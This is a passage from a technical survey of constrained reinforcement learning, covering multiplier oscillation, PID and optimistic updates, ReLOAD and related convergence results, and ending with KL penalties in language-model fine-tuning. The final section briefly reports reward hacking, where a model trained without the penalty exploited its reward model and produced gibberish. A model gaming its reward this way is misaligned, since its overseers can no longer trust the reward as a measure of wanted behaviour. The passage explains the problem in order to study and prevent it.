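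If every episode has the same cost, m equals c and λ = β(2c − d). With a limit of 25 and the default β = 0.1, the penalty starts at a cost of 12.5 and reaches 2.5 at the limit. It can't wind up, since it has no memory. But cost settles where the formula gives λ*, which is 17.5 for λ* = 1 and 32.5 for λ* = 4. Yu and colleagues prove that the method reaches the constrained optimum if β equals λ*/m, among other conditions, so the right setting depends on the unknown multiplier. In their tests, a wide range of settings worked. On a four-legged robot with a speed limit, final cost stayed below 25 for every β they tried, from 0.1 to infinity.

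On the four-legged robot, SDLA reduced the share of updates in which the cost exceeded the limit from 38.7% under PPO-Lagrangian to 6.7%, with almost the same final reward. On a two-legged walker, the share fell from 41.7% to 13.0%. In both tasks, the multiplier moved about ten times as much per update under SDLA as under PPO-Lagrangian, so a steady cost does not require a steady λ. An ablation replaced the average cost in the formula with the constant d/2, which also starts the penalty early. The four-legged robot then exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates, so an early start alone doesn't explain the improvement.

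Yu and colleagues also compared SDLA with archived PID results on HASARD, a benchmark in which agents see through a first-person camera. SDLA's average cost met the limit in all 18 settings. PID's met it in 9 and never exceeded it by more than 5%. SDLA often stayed far below the limit, as a controller without an integral term may do, but it earned more reward than PID in 17 settings. In one of these, its reward of 19.5 was twice that of archived PPO trained without a constraint. Differences in training or exploration must have contributed to this result, because adding a constraint never raises the best achievable reward, so a better multiplier alone can't explain it.

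*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also acts before cost reaches the limit, using a barrier penalty that grows as cost approaches it. The penalty's slope acts as the multiplier and equals 1/(τ × margin), up to a maximum of τ, where the margin is the distance below the limit and τ is a setting unrelated to SDLA's τ. With τ = 10, cost would settle 0.1 below the limit if λ* were 1, but the penalty would be too weak to hold the limit if λ* exceeded 10.

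### PPO-EAL's correction is a proportional term

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, combine a multiplier with a quadratic penalty on violations and add a correction to dual ascent:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d) + k_d (J_C − J_prev))

The update adds only the change in cost to the previous λ, as the recursive form of νPI does. As long as λ stays above zero, the correction is therefore a proportional term with K_P = k_d and, unlike ordinary momentum, damps the oscillations. The paper calls the correction momentum regulation and k_d a derivative gain.

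Ding, Gao and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated four-legged robot, with separate limits on how often its joints could exceed position, velocity and torque thresholds. Over five seeds, the correction cut the mean rate of torque violations from 0.0084% to 0.0042% of samples, below the limit of 0.005%. However, only two seeds clearly met all three limits, compared with one without the correction. They then changed the limits and kept every other setting fixed. The corrected version clearly met three of six combinations, and the uncorrected version met one. When they instead raised the quadratic penalty to 50 or 100 times its default without retuning k_d, the uncorrected version no longer met all the limits.

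On a real robot arm that fitted gears onto a shaft, the average peak contact force in successful trials was 53.4 newtons with plain PPO, 28.7 with PPO-EAL and 21.5 with the correction. Training limited how often the force could exceed 15 newtons but not its peak, so even the lowest average peak was above that threshold. The experiments include no PID baseline, so they don't test whether the quadratic penalty adds anything to an ordinary proportional term.

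## Optimistic and extragradient updates, and when damping one side is enough

Game theorists arrived at the proportional term through extragradient and optimistic updates, which prevent cycling by estimating where the next step will lead. Normally both players use these updates, whereas PID control changes only the update for λ. Moskovitz and colleagues proved that in some games one optimistic player is not enough, which seems to contradict the results of PID control. The two findings are consistent once we account for the size of the gain and the order of the updates.

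### The two updates

Let z stand for the variables of both players and F(z) for the direction in which the players want to move from z. A plain simultaneous step is z + ηF(z). The extragradient update, which Korpelevich published in 1976, takes a trial step first:

trial point: z′ = z + ηF(z)

new point: z + ηF(z′)

The second line starts from z again and uses only the direction found at the trial point. Nesterov momentum instead continues from the trial point, and it does not converge on the game xy. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) note in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* that Korpelevich mentioned Polyak's 1963 proposal to use "extrapolated" prices for stability. In a constrained problem, λ is such a price.

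A variant that Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to Popov (1980), among others, saves one of the two gradient evaluations. For the trial step it reuses the gradient from the previous trial point. If the variables have no bounds, the successive trial points then follow the optimistic update:

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + 2ηF(zₖ) − ηF(zₖ₋₁)

The two versions may differ once λ reaches its lower bound of zero. Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues applied this update to GANs in *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017). It came from online learning, where an algorithm may guess the next gradient before seeing it. Here the algorithm guesses that the next gradient will equal the current one.

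### Why the path bends inwards

On the game xy, F is (−y, x). From (3, 4) with η = 0.2, a plain simultaneous step leads to (2.2, 4.6) and increases the distance from the solution from 5 to 5.10. The extragradient update treats this as the trial point and uses its direction, (−4.6, 2.2), for the real step:

x = 3 − 0.2 × 4.6 = 2.08

y = 4 + 0.2 × 2.2 = 4.44

The distance is now 4.90. The new point differs from the plain step's by (−0.12, −0.16), which is −0.04 times (3, 4), so the correction points straight from the starting point to the solution.

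This happens because F turns every vector by 90 degrees. The players first move sideways, and the resulting change in F is that movement turned another 90 degrees. The two turns add up to 180 degrees, so the change points back to the centre. For this game, the result is identical to the symplectic gradient adjustment with c = η, but the program doesn't calculate any second derivatives.

The optimistic update gets the same correction one step later. It has no earlier gradient at the start, so its first step is the plain one to (2.2, 4.6). The second step is

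x = 2.2 − 0.4 × 4.6 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.16

y = 4.6 + 0.4 × 2.2 − 0.2 × 3 = 4.88

and the distance falls from 5.10 to 5.02. Another plain step would have raised it to 5.20. The third step brings it down to 4.91.

Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*, explain both updates as approximations of a third one, the proximal point method. Its step uses the gradient at the point where the step ends:

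zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + ηF(zₖ₊₁)

A plain step follows the tangent at its starting point, so it ends outside the circle. The proximal step follows the tangent at its end point, so it ends on a smaller circle for any step size. From (3, 4) it leads to (2.12, 4.42), very close to the extragradient result. For a neural network, each proximal step would require solving a system of equations in all the parameters, so the two approximations are the practical versions.

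### What each update costs

The table compares the updates on xy when both players use them simultaneously. The last two columns give the factor by which the squared distance to the solution changes in the long run.

| Update | Gradient evaluations per step | Step sizes that converge | Factor per step at η = 0.2 | Best factor per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | none | 1.040 | none below 1 |
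| Extragradient | 2 | below 1 | 0.962 | 0.87 |
| Optimistic | 1 | below 0.58 | 0.958 | 0.50 |

Extragradient tolerates larger steps, but the optimistic update is faster per gradient evaluation. Mokhtari and colleagues prove that in bilinear games with more variables, the number of steps grows at the same rate for both methods as conditioning worsens, so extragradient's second gradient evaluation does not improve that rate.

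The second evaluation takes more work in reinforcement learning than in a GAN, because measuring the trial policy's constraint violation normally requires new episodes from that policy. An iteration that used 30,000 environment steps would then use 60,000. If the limit applies throughout training, the trial policy's unsafe steps count as well.

The optimistic update needs memory instead. It stores one number for λ, the previous violation. For the policy, it stores either the previous gradient, which has one entry per network parameter, or the previous network, from which it can recompute that gradient.

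### The optimistic multiplier step

The gradient for λ is the violation v, so the optimistic update of the multiplier is

λ ← max(0, λ + η (2vₖ − vₖ₋₁))

and regrouping the terms gives

λ ← max(0, λ + ηvₖ + η (vₖ − vₖ₋₁))

The first added term is dual ascent. The second is the recursive form of a proportional term with a gain of η. As Sohrabi and colleagues point out, an optimistic multiplier is therefore a PI controller whose gains both equal the step size.

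With equal gains, λ starts to fall as soon as a violation is less than half of the one before.

Daskalakis and colleagues also tried other guesses for the next gradient, including a discounted average of past gradients. Using that average to update λ gives νPI, again with both gains equal to the step size.

The optimistic update requires K_P to equal K_I, which is a severe restriction. In the running example both are 0.02, but critical damping requires a K_P ten times as large. Mokhtari and colleagues generalized the update by giving the correction its own coefficient, but their convergence theorem for bilinear games assumes that both players are optimistic and only covers coefficients close to the step size.

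### One optimistic player with simultaneous steps

Moskovitz and colleagues would have preferred to make only the multiplier optimistic, because the policy could then use an unmodified standard algorithm. Their lemma shows that this isn't guaranteed to work in general. The counterexample is the game xy, where one player uses optimistic updates, the other uses plain updates, and both move simultaneously.

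The calculation is easy to extend to any proportional gain κ. Let x be the plain player, in the role of the policy, and y the player with the extra term, in the role of the multiplier:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − ηyₖ

yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + ηxₖ + κ (xₖ − xₖ₋₁)

To find out whether the players converge, look for solutions in which every step multiplies both variables by the same number μ. The first equation then gives y = −(μ − 1)x/η. Substituting this into the second and multiplying by −ημ leaves the characteristic polynomial

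μ³ − 2μ² + (1 + η² + κη)μ − κη = 0

At κ = η this is the cubic in the proof of the lemma. The players converge if all three roots have a modulus (absolute value) below 1. The Jury test, a standard check for polynomials, turns this into inequalities on the coefficients. Two of them always hold here, and the other two are

κη < 1

1 − (κη)² > 1 + η² − κη

Subtracting 1 from both sides of the last line, rearranging and dividing by η gives the condition

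κ (1 − κη) > η

The optimistic value κ = η fails at every step size, because η(1 − η²) is always less than η, but it fails narrowly. At η = 0.1, κ must exceed 0.101. With κ = 0.1 the swings grow by 0.3% per cycle, slowly enough to look like a closed cycle in a plot. By comparison, they grow by 37% per cycle with two plain players and shrink by 27% per cycle with κ = 0.2.

The gain κ also has an upper limit, which is 9.9 at η = 0.1. For step sizes of 0.5 or more, no gain satisfies the condition.

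The threshold comes from a rough balance between growth and damping. Simultaneous steps of finite size increase the squared distance by a fraction of about η² per step, and the proportional term reduces it by a fraction of about κη. When κ equals η, the two effects nearly cancel, leaving growth of about η⁴ per step. If both players are optimistic, two corrections counter the growth, and at η = 0.1 the swings shrink by 27% per cycle.

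### The same player with alternating steps

Now suppose that y moves first and x responds to the new value:

yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + ηxₖ + κ (xₖ − xₖ₋₁)

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − ηyₖ₊₁

The same substitution gives a quadratic:

μ² − (2 − η² − κη)μ + (1 − κη) = 0

While the players oscillate, the two roots are complex conjugates, and their squared modulus is the constant term, 1 − κη. Any positive κ makes this less than 1. The only other requirement is κη < 2 − η²/2, so at η = 0.1 the gain κ can be as high as 19.9.

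The table shows the size of each swing relative to the one a cycle earlier, at η = 0.1.

| Gain κ of one player | Simultaneous steps | Alternating steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 137% | 100% |
| 0.1 (optimistic) | 100.3% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 53% |
| 1 | 3% | 2% |

The order of the updates matters most when the gain is small. When the players alternate steps, one optimistic player is enough for convergence in the game used as the counterexample. The lemma still holds for the scheme that Moskovitz and colleagues analyse, in which each player responds only to the other's earlier moves.

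The right-hand column is consistent with a theorem by Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien. They prove that, for any positive gain, alternating steps converge if the step sizes are small enough, the objective is smooth and convex, the constraints are independent linear equalities, and the solution is unique. The game xy is the simplest case, with a zero objective and the constraint x = 0.

Their proof also shows where the damping comes from. Split y into a running total s and the proportional term, so that yₖ₊₁ = sₖ + κxₖ. The two alternating updates become

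xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η (sₖ + κxₖ)

sₖ₊₁ = sₖ + ηxₖ₊₁

These updates are plain alternating steps on a different game, sx + ½κx², which adds a quadratic penalty on violations. The extra term in the multiplier gives the policy's side the curvature it lacks. In Polyak's terms, the policy responds to an extrapolated multiplier, s + κx, instead of the current one, s.

For equality constraints, the two algorithms produce the same sequence of policies if their starting values match. This holds even if the policy uses Adam, because Adam receives the same gradients from both. For inequality constraints, the sequences can differ because of the floor on the multiplier, but the two algorithms still have the same stable solutions.

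### Why PID control can work on λ alone

The lemma does not apply to PID control, for two reasons. First, the proportional gain is set separately, and users choose it well above the integral gain. Most of Stooke and colleagues' successful Safety Gym runs combined a K_P of 0.25 or 1 with a K_I below 0.1. Second, their algorithm updates λ before the policy, so the steps alternate.

In the units of the running example, κ is ten times K_P and η is 0.2. With simultaneous steps, K_P must exceed 0.0209, so the optimistic value of 0.02 is slightly too small and the critical value of 0.2 is well above the threshold. With alternating steps, K_P = 0.02 reduces each swing to 53% of the one a cycle earlier. However, averaging costs over old episodes with the window in OmniSafe's tutorial would cancel about 0.03 of the 0.04 of damping that this K_P supplies, leaving little protection.

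Moskovitz and colleagues observe that PID control has no guarantee for the final policy and suggest that their lemma may explain why. On the objective xy, whether PID control converges depends on the gain and the order of the updates, so the lemma gives no general reason to expect PID control to fail. It does give a reason not to assume that setting K_P equal to the step size solves the problem.

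### Optimism in GAN training

The clearest experiment by Daskalakis and colleagues uses a GAN simple enough to be a bilinear game. The data were points scattered around (3, 4), the generator could only shift its random inputs by a vector θ, and the discriminator was a linear function. Gradient descent circled the solution at every step size. Momentum, a penalty on the discriminator's gradient and extra discriminator steps narrowed the cycle but never removed it. Optimistic updates by both players brought θ to (3, 4).

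For general bilinear games, they prove that the last iterate comes within a small distance of a solution, and this distance shrinks with the step size. Mokhtari and colleagues later proved convergence to the solution itself when it is unique.

Their second test used 40,000 short DNA sequences drawn from a known distribution, so they could measure how far the generator's output was from that distribution. They trained 50 models for each optimizer and learning rate. When they selected models by the discriminator's loss on held-out data, optimistic gradient descent ended closer to the true distribution than ordinary gradient descent with or without momentum. When they used the models from the last epoch, Optimistic Adam, which applies the same correction to Adam's steps, did best. Optimistic Adam also gave a higher inception score than Adam on CIFAR-10 images.

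In both the DNA and the image experiments, optimism worked better with one discriminator step per generator step than with the usual five. Daskalakis and colleagues had expected this, because the method relies on the next gradient resembling the last one, and five discriminator steps make the gradient less predictable. Ordinary Adam showed the opposite pattern, doing poorly with one discriminator step per generator step.

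Gidel, Berard and colleagues added extrapolation and parameter averaging to standard GAN optimizers and improved two measures of image quality on CIFAR-10 by 4% to 6% over an earlier method. These gains support using the methods, but image quality is only indirect evidence about cycling. The small bilinear GAN is better evidence because its solution is known.

### Noise, batches and curved objectives

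The calculations above assume exact gradients. If each violation estimate has an independent error, the combination 2vₖ − vₖ₋₁ has a typical error √5, or about 2.2, times as large. In the running example, errors of 5 in the estimates shift λ by 0.1 per iteration under dual ascent and by 0.22 under the optimistic step. The next update subtracts half of what each error added, so the extra noise doesn't accumulate. In the small GAN, Daskalakis and colleagues found that optimism remained stable with noisy gradients as long as the batches were reasonably large.

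Noise affects the correction more than the step as a whole, because the correction is the difference between two estimates. If each estimate is typically off by 5, the difference is typically off by about 7, while cost in the running example changes by at most 2 per iteration. Most of the trend the controller responds to is then sampling error. Filtering reduces this error but adds a delay.

The problem is worse for the policy because its current and previous gradients come from different batches of states and actions. Subtracting them mixes the change in the policy with the change in the data. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore keep a copy of the previous value network and evaluate the old and new networks on the same batch, for λ as well as for the policy, so the difference reflects only what training has changed. In their ablation, storing old gradients was almost as good in a problem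 with two states but clearly worse in simulated robot tasks, where the batches differ more. The drawback of using the value networks is that any bias in the critic also affects λ.

Nonconvexity further limits the theory. Moskovitz and colleagues prove convergence for occupancy shares, not network parameters, and acknowledge that they have no theory for the nonconvex case. In general games, optimistic updates may also settle at points that plain updates would leave, and some of those points are not solutions. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that, under standard regularity conditions, optimistic updates to only the multiplier of a constrained problem do not add such false solutions. The additional stable points are exactly the local solutions where gradient descent-ascent is unstable. This result is local, and global convergence with inequality constraints remains an open question even for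 convex problems.

The assumption of one policy step per multiplier step matters here too. If the program takes several policy steps, only the first matches a step on the objective with the quadratic penalty. The later ones minimize the ordinary Lagrangian with λ frozen, and they may move the policy away from the solution if that function curves downward nearby. For algorithms that take several steps, as PPO does, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend adding the quadratic penalty to the policy's objective explicitly, so that it acts on every policy step.

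## Making the final policy converge in constrained reinforcement learning

Optimistic steps by both players solve the game xy, and some CMDPs contain exactly that game. In 2023, two groups applied this idea to reinforcement learning to get a guarantee for the final policy. Moskovitz and colleagues built ReLOAD, in which the policy and λ both take optimistic steps, and Ding and colleagues proved convergence rates for two related methods.

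### Averages and final policies

Let μₖ be the occupancy measure of the policy at iteration k, the discounted share of time it spends in each state-action pair. An algorithm has average-iterate convergence if

(μ₁ + … + μ_K)/K and (λ₁ + … + λ_K)/K

approach a solution as K grows. It has last-iterate convergence if μ_K and λ_K themselves do. The second property implies the first, but not the other way round.

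In a small problem, averaging is still useful. The program averages the occupancy measures and, in each state, divides each action's average by the state's total to get a single policy. A large problem has too many state-action pairs for this, so theorists instead use a mixture policy, which stores every policy from training and picks one at random for each use. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that this takes a lot of memory and satisfies the constraint only on average, so the policy picked may violate it badly.

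Averaging the network's weights takes far less memory, but it does not average the policies' behaviour. Suppose a policy has one weight w and takes a shortcut with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). It takes the shortcut 98% of the time at w = 4 and 27% at w = −1. The mean of these two rates is 63%, but the averaged weight of 1.5 gives 82%. In a network with several layers, the weights also multiply one another, so the averaged network may behave unlike any of the original policies.

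### A task where reward and cost coincide

Moskovitz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a CMDP that has two states and two actions. Action 1 leads to state 1 and earns a reward of 1, and action 2 leads to state 2 and earns nothing. The cost equals the reward and the cost limit is one half, so the agent may choose action 1 at most half of the time. A robot that should run fast without overloading its joints faces a similar conflict between reward and cost.

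Choosing between the actions with equal probability is optimal. With a random starting state, as in the experiments, a policy that alternates between the states also averages one half. If the starting state is fixed, no deterministic policy meets the limit exactly at the paper's discount factor of 0.9, and the optimal policy must randomize.

With J scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the Lagrangian is

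L = J − λ (J − ½) = ½ − (λ − 1)(J − ½)

Apart from the constant, this is the game xy with x = J − ½ and y = λ − 1, and it has no term that damps the cycle.

The formula also shows why knowing the optimal multiplier is not enough to find the optimal policy. At λ* = 1 the second term vanishes, so L is ½ for every policy. An agent that always chooses action 1 incurs twice the permitted cost, yet it scores as well as one that chooses it half of the time. Only at J = ½ would λ stay constant, since it would rise at any higher J and fall at any lower one. In general, the constrained solution maximizes J − λ*J_C, but other policies may maximize it too. Moskovitz et al. and Ding et al. use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that a fixed λ* suffices.

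### ReLOAD's two updates

Let qₖ(s, a) be the expected reward minus λₖ times the expected cost after action a in state s. ReLOAD's updates are

πₖ₊₁(a|s) ∝ πₖ(a|s) exp(α (2qₖ(s, a) − qₖ₋₁(s, a)))

λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + η (2J_C(πₖ) − J_C(πₖ₋₁) − d))

where α and η are step sizes and the sign ∝ means that the program rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The first line is an optimistic step with a penalty on the KL divergence from the current policy.

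In the two-state task, suppose λ rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and the policy is the same in both states. The advantage of action 1 over action 2 then falls from 0.2 to 0.1. A plain update would still make action 1 more likely. The optimistic update uses 2 × 0.1 − 0.2 = 0, so it stops making action 1 more likely before λ reaches 1.

With neural networks, ReLOAD runs the previous value network on the new batch to get qₖ₋₁ for the same states and actions as qₖ. It also needs a trust region, a limit on how far the policy moves in one iteration. Some base algorithms already include one. IMPALA, a distributed algorithm, does not, so Moskovitz and colleagues added one.

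### From the toy task to Catch

With the two-state policy stored as a table, the plain algorithm oscillated, but its average converged, as did ReLOAD's current policy. Moskovitz and colleagues then replaced the table with a network that had one hidden layer of 16 units. ReLOAD still approached the solution, with some noise from its value estimates. The plain algorithm circled the solution without reaching it, and averaging its weights no longer helped. ReLOAD without the trust region also failed to converge, so optimism alone was not enough.

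In Catch, a game with falling balls, each step in the three leftmost columns adds a cost of 0.2, and the limit of 1 allows about one trip to the left per episode. ReLOAD's agent learned to wait on the right until the last moment and still catch the ball, while the plain agent caught the ball and stayed within the limit only on average.

### The Real-World RL Suite

This suite mainly tests whether optimism does harm, since its limits were too extreme to cause oscillation. Moskovitz and colleagues used three tasks with 12 settings each and compared ReLOAD with a tuned fixed penalty, a plain Lagrangian method and MetaL, which adapts λ's step size during training. All results are means over eight seeds.

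ReLOAD had the highest weighted reward in 20 of the 36 settings, including eight of the nine with the most demanding safety coefficient. In one of these, a four-legged robot with the fixed penalty earned a reward of 1,000 but exceeded its limit by 453, while ReLOAD earned 664 and exceeded the limit by 6. But on the walker, ReLOAD led in only two of 12 settings, and in one of the others it scored 747 while the plain Lagrangian method scored 956.

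The cart-and-pole results depend heavily on how the score weights violations. ReLOAD had the highest weighted reward in all 12 settings, but that score subtracts only about 0.04 per unit of violation. In the easiest setting, ReLOAD's violation was 77, while the other methods' violations were below 1. ReLOAD also ran on a different base algorithm (DMPO) from the baselines (D4PG), so the comparison doesn't isolate ReLOAD's effect.

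### The Oscillating Control Suite

To test damping, Moskovitz and colleagues chose five tasks whose constraints made standard agents oscillate. Within each task, all methods use the same base algorithm, which is IMPALA for the first two tasks and DMPO for the other three. The table gives the weighted reward with standard errors over eight seeds.

| Task and constrained quantity | Dual ascent | PID | Fixed λ | ReLOAD |
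|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, height | 355 ± 28 | 408 ± 13 | 357 ± 33 | 549 ± 2 |
| Reacher, velocity | 437 ± 32 | 429 ± 26 | 894 ± 9 | 938 ± 3 |
| Walker, velocity | 196 ± 58 | 300 ± 19 | 118 ± 16 | 321 ± 49 |
| Quadruped, torque | −255 ± 24 | −232 ± 21 | −328 ± 36 | −137 ± 56 |
| Humanoid, height | 93 ± 77 | 40 ± 67 | −46 ± 0 | 114 ± 44 |

ReLOAD has the highest mean in every row. Its lead over PID is clear in the first two rows but well within the errors in the third, and its lead over dual ascent is also well within the errors in the last row. All PID runs used K_P = 0.95 and K_D = 0.9. Since good gains depend on the units of reward and cost, PID might have done better with gains tuned for each task.

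Under the height limit, ReLOAD's walker learned to move forward on its knees. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to keep its tip inside a target. With ReLOAD, the arm moved quickly and stayed in the target, while the plain agent either stopped in the target or swung in circles regardless of it.

The results with fixed multipliers illustrate the scalarization fallacy. Each multiplier was the average of the plain agents' final multipliers. The humanoid trained this way earned no reward, while the walker with the velocity constraint earned 933 and its reported violation was more than three times that of any other method. A fixed λ permits one-sided policies like these, although an error in the estimated λ* would have a similar effect. On Reacher, the fixed multiplier worked well.

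ReLOAD did not have the smallest violation in any of the five tasks. On the height-limited walker, its violation was 39, compared with 5.5 for dual ascent, but it earned 64% more reward. In the DMPO results for the walker's velocity constraint, which has a limit of 155, four of the five methods have reported violations between 150 and 154. This suggests that the violation column contains total cost instead of the excess over the limit. The weighted reward subtracts these figures in full, so it may penalize policies that satisfy the constraint.

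Two ablations support ReLOAD's design. The score on Reacher fell from 938 to 22 when an optimizer applied the optimistic correction to stored gradients, without the old value network. Removing the trust region lowered the walker's score under the height limit from 549 to 387.

### Regularization and its bias

Ding and colleagues' first method, RPG-PD, takes plain steps on the Lagrangian with their entropy bonus and quadratic term:

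L + τ (entropy of the policy + ½λ²)

Here τ sets the strength of both terms, and the policy and λ use the same step size η.

The size of τ determines how far the solution shifts. Suppose the agent of the two-state task makes just one choice per episode, and call its probability of choosing action 1 p. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

p = ½ + τλ

log(p/(1 − p)) = (1 − λ)/τ

At τ = 0.08, the value in the paper's experiment, the solution is λ = 0.97 and p = 0.58. The agent exceeds the limit of 0.5 by 0.08, and further training does not reduce this violation. Tightening the limit to 0.42 would bring p back to exactly 0.5. Ding and colleagues prove more generally that a suitable safety margin removes the violation from late policies while keeping their reward close to the optimum.

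Their convergence theorem has a similar trade-off. The distance to the regularized solution shrinks by a factor of e^(−ητ) per iteration until it reaches a floor proportional to η/τ. To bring both the lost reward and the violation below ε, τ has to shrink like ε² and η like ε⁴, which makes the overall convergence sublinear. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of iterations grows like 1/ε⁶, so halving the error takes 64 times as many iterations.

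The theorem assumes that some policy stays strictly below the limit and that the algorithm has the exact value of every action under the current policy. The algorithm keeps every action's probability above a small minimum, because the entropy gradient would otherwise grow without bound. A second theorem covers policies that are linear in fixed features of states and actions. It assumes that the data cover the features relevant to the optimal policy and that estimation and approximation errors are of order ε⁸.

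### The optimistic method's linear rate

The second method, OPG-PD, applies Popov's variant of extragradient to both the policy and λ. It adds no regularization, so it has no bias to remove.

Each iteration shrinks the distance to the solution to at most 1/(1 + C) of its previous value, where C is a positive constant. This linear rate is far faster than a sublinear one once the error is small, because the number of iterations needed to reach error ε grows only as a power of log(1/ε).

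The theorem needs more assumptions than the one for RPG-PD. Besides exact values and a strictly safe policy, it requires a small step size and a positive probability of starting in every state, and all optimal policies must visit any given state equally often. The two-state task satisfies the last condition even though it has several optimal policies, because each spends half its time in each state. A robot that always starts in the same position violates the condition on starting states.

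The constant C also shrinks as the number of states and actions grows or as the least likely starting state becomes less likely. If C were one millionth, reducing the bound by a factor of ten would take 2.3 million iterations. Lu and colleagues criticize the rate for depending on constants that may be unbounded.

In Ding and colleagues' small experiment, every method used a step size of 0.1. The plain method oscillated, and its final policy violated the constraint. RPG-PD oscillated early on but settled, ending with slightly less reward than OPG-PD, which barely oscillated. PID control also avoided oscillation but earned much less reward. Like ReLOAD's tabular tests, this experiment shows how the updates behave with little or no sampling noise.

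### Several policy steps, sampled data

With an entropy bonus, a fixed multiplier also determines a unique best policy. In the one-choice example, that policy satisfies log(p/(1 − p)) = (1 − λ)/τ, so at λ = 1 it chooses each action half of the time. Lowering τ reduces the bias from the entropy bonus but makes the policy more sensitive to errors in λ. If λ is 0.99 instead of 1, p is 0.53 at τ = 0.08 but 0.73 at τ = 0.01.

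Lu and colleagues build on this uniqueness. Their algorithm adds the entropy bonus and a quadratic term in λ, takes K policy steps for each update of λ, and finally trains a policy for the last λ. If λ moves slowly enough, the policy can track its moving target without ever solving the inner problem completely. The number of policy gradient evaluations grows like

1/ε^(2 + 3/2ᴷ)

again apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent is 3.5 with one policy step, 2.75 with two, and approaches 2 with many. Extra policy steps thus help here, whereas on a Lagrangian that curves downward they may lead the policy away from the solution. The entropy bonus makes the difference by giving the policy a single target for every λ.

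The proof does not require training to start in every state, but the step size for λ has to shrink like ε^2.5 when K = 1. The first policy must also be close to optimal for the initial λ. In tabular tests with every method tuned, the algorithm did not oscillate and reached the solution faster than ReLOAD and RPG-PD. Lu and colleagues leave large control tasks to future work.

*Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2024) accounts for sampling noise. Its algorithm uses the same two regularizers as RPG-PD but estimates values and gradients from sampled episodes, and its policy may be a neural network. If the network can represent every policy required, the number of samples needed to reach error ε grows like 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε⁷ in the best earlier result for such policies. Halving the error then takes 16 times as many samples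 instead of 128. No method can do better than 1/ε².

A network with limited capacity leaves a permanent error proportional to the sixth root of the approximation error. An approximation error of one millionth contributes a term of order 0.1. The sampling procedure also starts a new trajectory from the same state for each possible action, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible on a physical robot.

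### Which guarantees reach deep reinforcement learning

*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the field's goal as last-iterate guarantees for several constraints at once, with rates that don't depend on the number of states and actions. The table compares what the five methods' theorems cover and omits logarithmic factors from the polynomial rates.

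| Method | Policies covered | Values and gradients | Effort for an error of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLOAD | Occupancy measures | Exact | No rate given for CMDPs |
| RPG-PD | Tables, fixed features | Exact, or with small errors | 1/ε⁶ iterations |
| OPG-PD | Tables | Exact | log²(1/ε) iterations |
| Lu and colleagues, K = 1 | Tables, fixed features | Exact, or with small errors | 1/ε^3.5 gradient evaluations |
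| Mondal and Aggarwal | General, including neural networks | Sampled | 1/ε⁴ samples, if the network is expressive enough |

ReLOAD's theorem covers any constant step size below one half, but its proof of a convergence rate requires curvature that the Lagrangian of a CMDP lacks. The deep versions used for the control results have no convergence proof.

Only Mondal and Aggarwal's theorem covers neural networks, and according to Lu and colleagues it assumes that every direction in parameter space changes the policy. Standard networks break this assumption. If a network outputs a score for each action and converts the scores to probabilities, adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

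PPO-Lagrangian is further from the setting of all five theorems. It restricts its policy updates by clipping, reuses each batch several times and has no quadratic term in λ. It also usually fails to satisfy the older proofs' assumption that λ changes more slowly than the policy. Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, found that the default step sizes for λ in three widely used codebases, including OmniSafe, are 117 to 167 times those for the policy, the opposite of what the proofs assume. Ding and colleagues add that an asymptotic proof, even where it applies, allows oscillation and overshoot for any finite time.

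Baelde also identifies a cause of oscillation that none of the five theorems covers. In all three codebases, the policy learns from a cost critic while λ responds to measured costs. If the environment changes periodically, the critic lags behind the measurements, and this mismatch can make oscillations grow when the environment's frequency is about twice the frequency at which the policy and multiplier oscillate. In tests with another deep algorithm, soft actor-critic, λ swung once for every two cycles of the environment. Using one critic for both updates suppressed this oscillation but left a steady offset equal to the critic's bias. A proportional term also suppressed most of the oscillation, contrary to the linear theory's prediction, because the floor at λ = 0 limited the swings.

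## Holding a language model to a KL target

Reinforcement learning for language models often uses a penalty to limit KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of its starting point. The penalty's weight is written β. If a controller adjusts β during training to hold KL at a target, β is a Lagrange multiplier and may lag and overshoot as λ does.

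### Why training penalizes drift

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in a positive or vividly descriptive style. Human labellers chose the best of four continuations, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. The researchers then used PPO to train the language model to score well on the reward model.

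A reward model is only reliable on text similar to the text it was trained on. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for the KL penalty, since a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the penalty, using an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward, it wrote strings of cheerful gibberish such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily".

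They therefore trained on the reward

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability of the text under the trained model and ρ is its probability under the reference model. Averaged over the trained model's own outputs, log(π/ρ) is the KL divergence, measured in nats. At 6 nats, the trained model typically gives its outputs about 400 times the probability that the reference model does (e⁶ ≈ 403). The penalty also preserves some randomness in the outputs, and in the style tasks it kept the text coherent and on topic, which the labellers did not have to judge.

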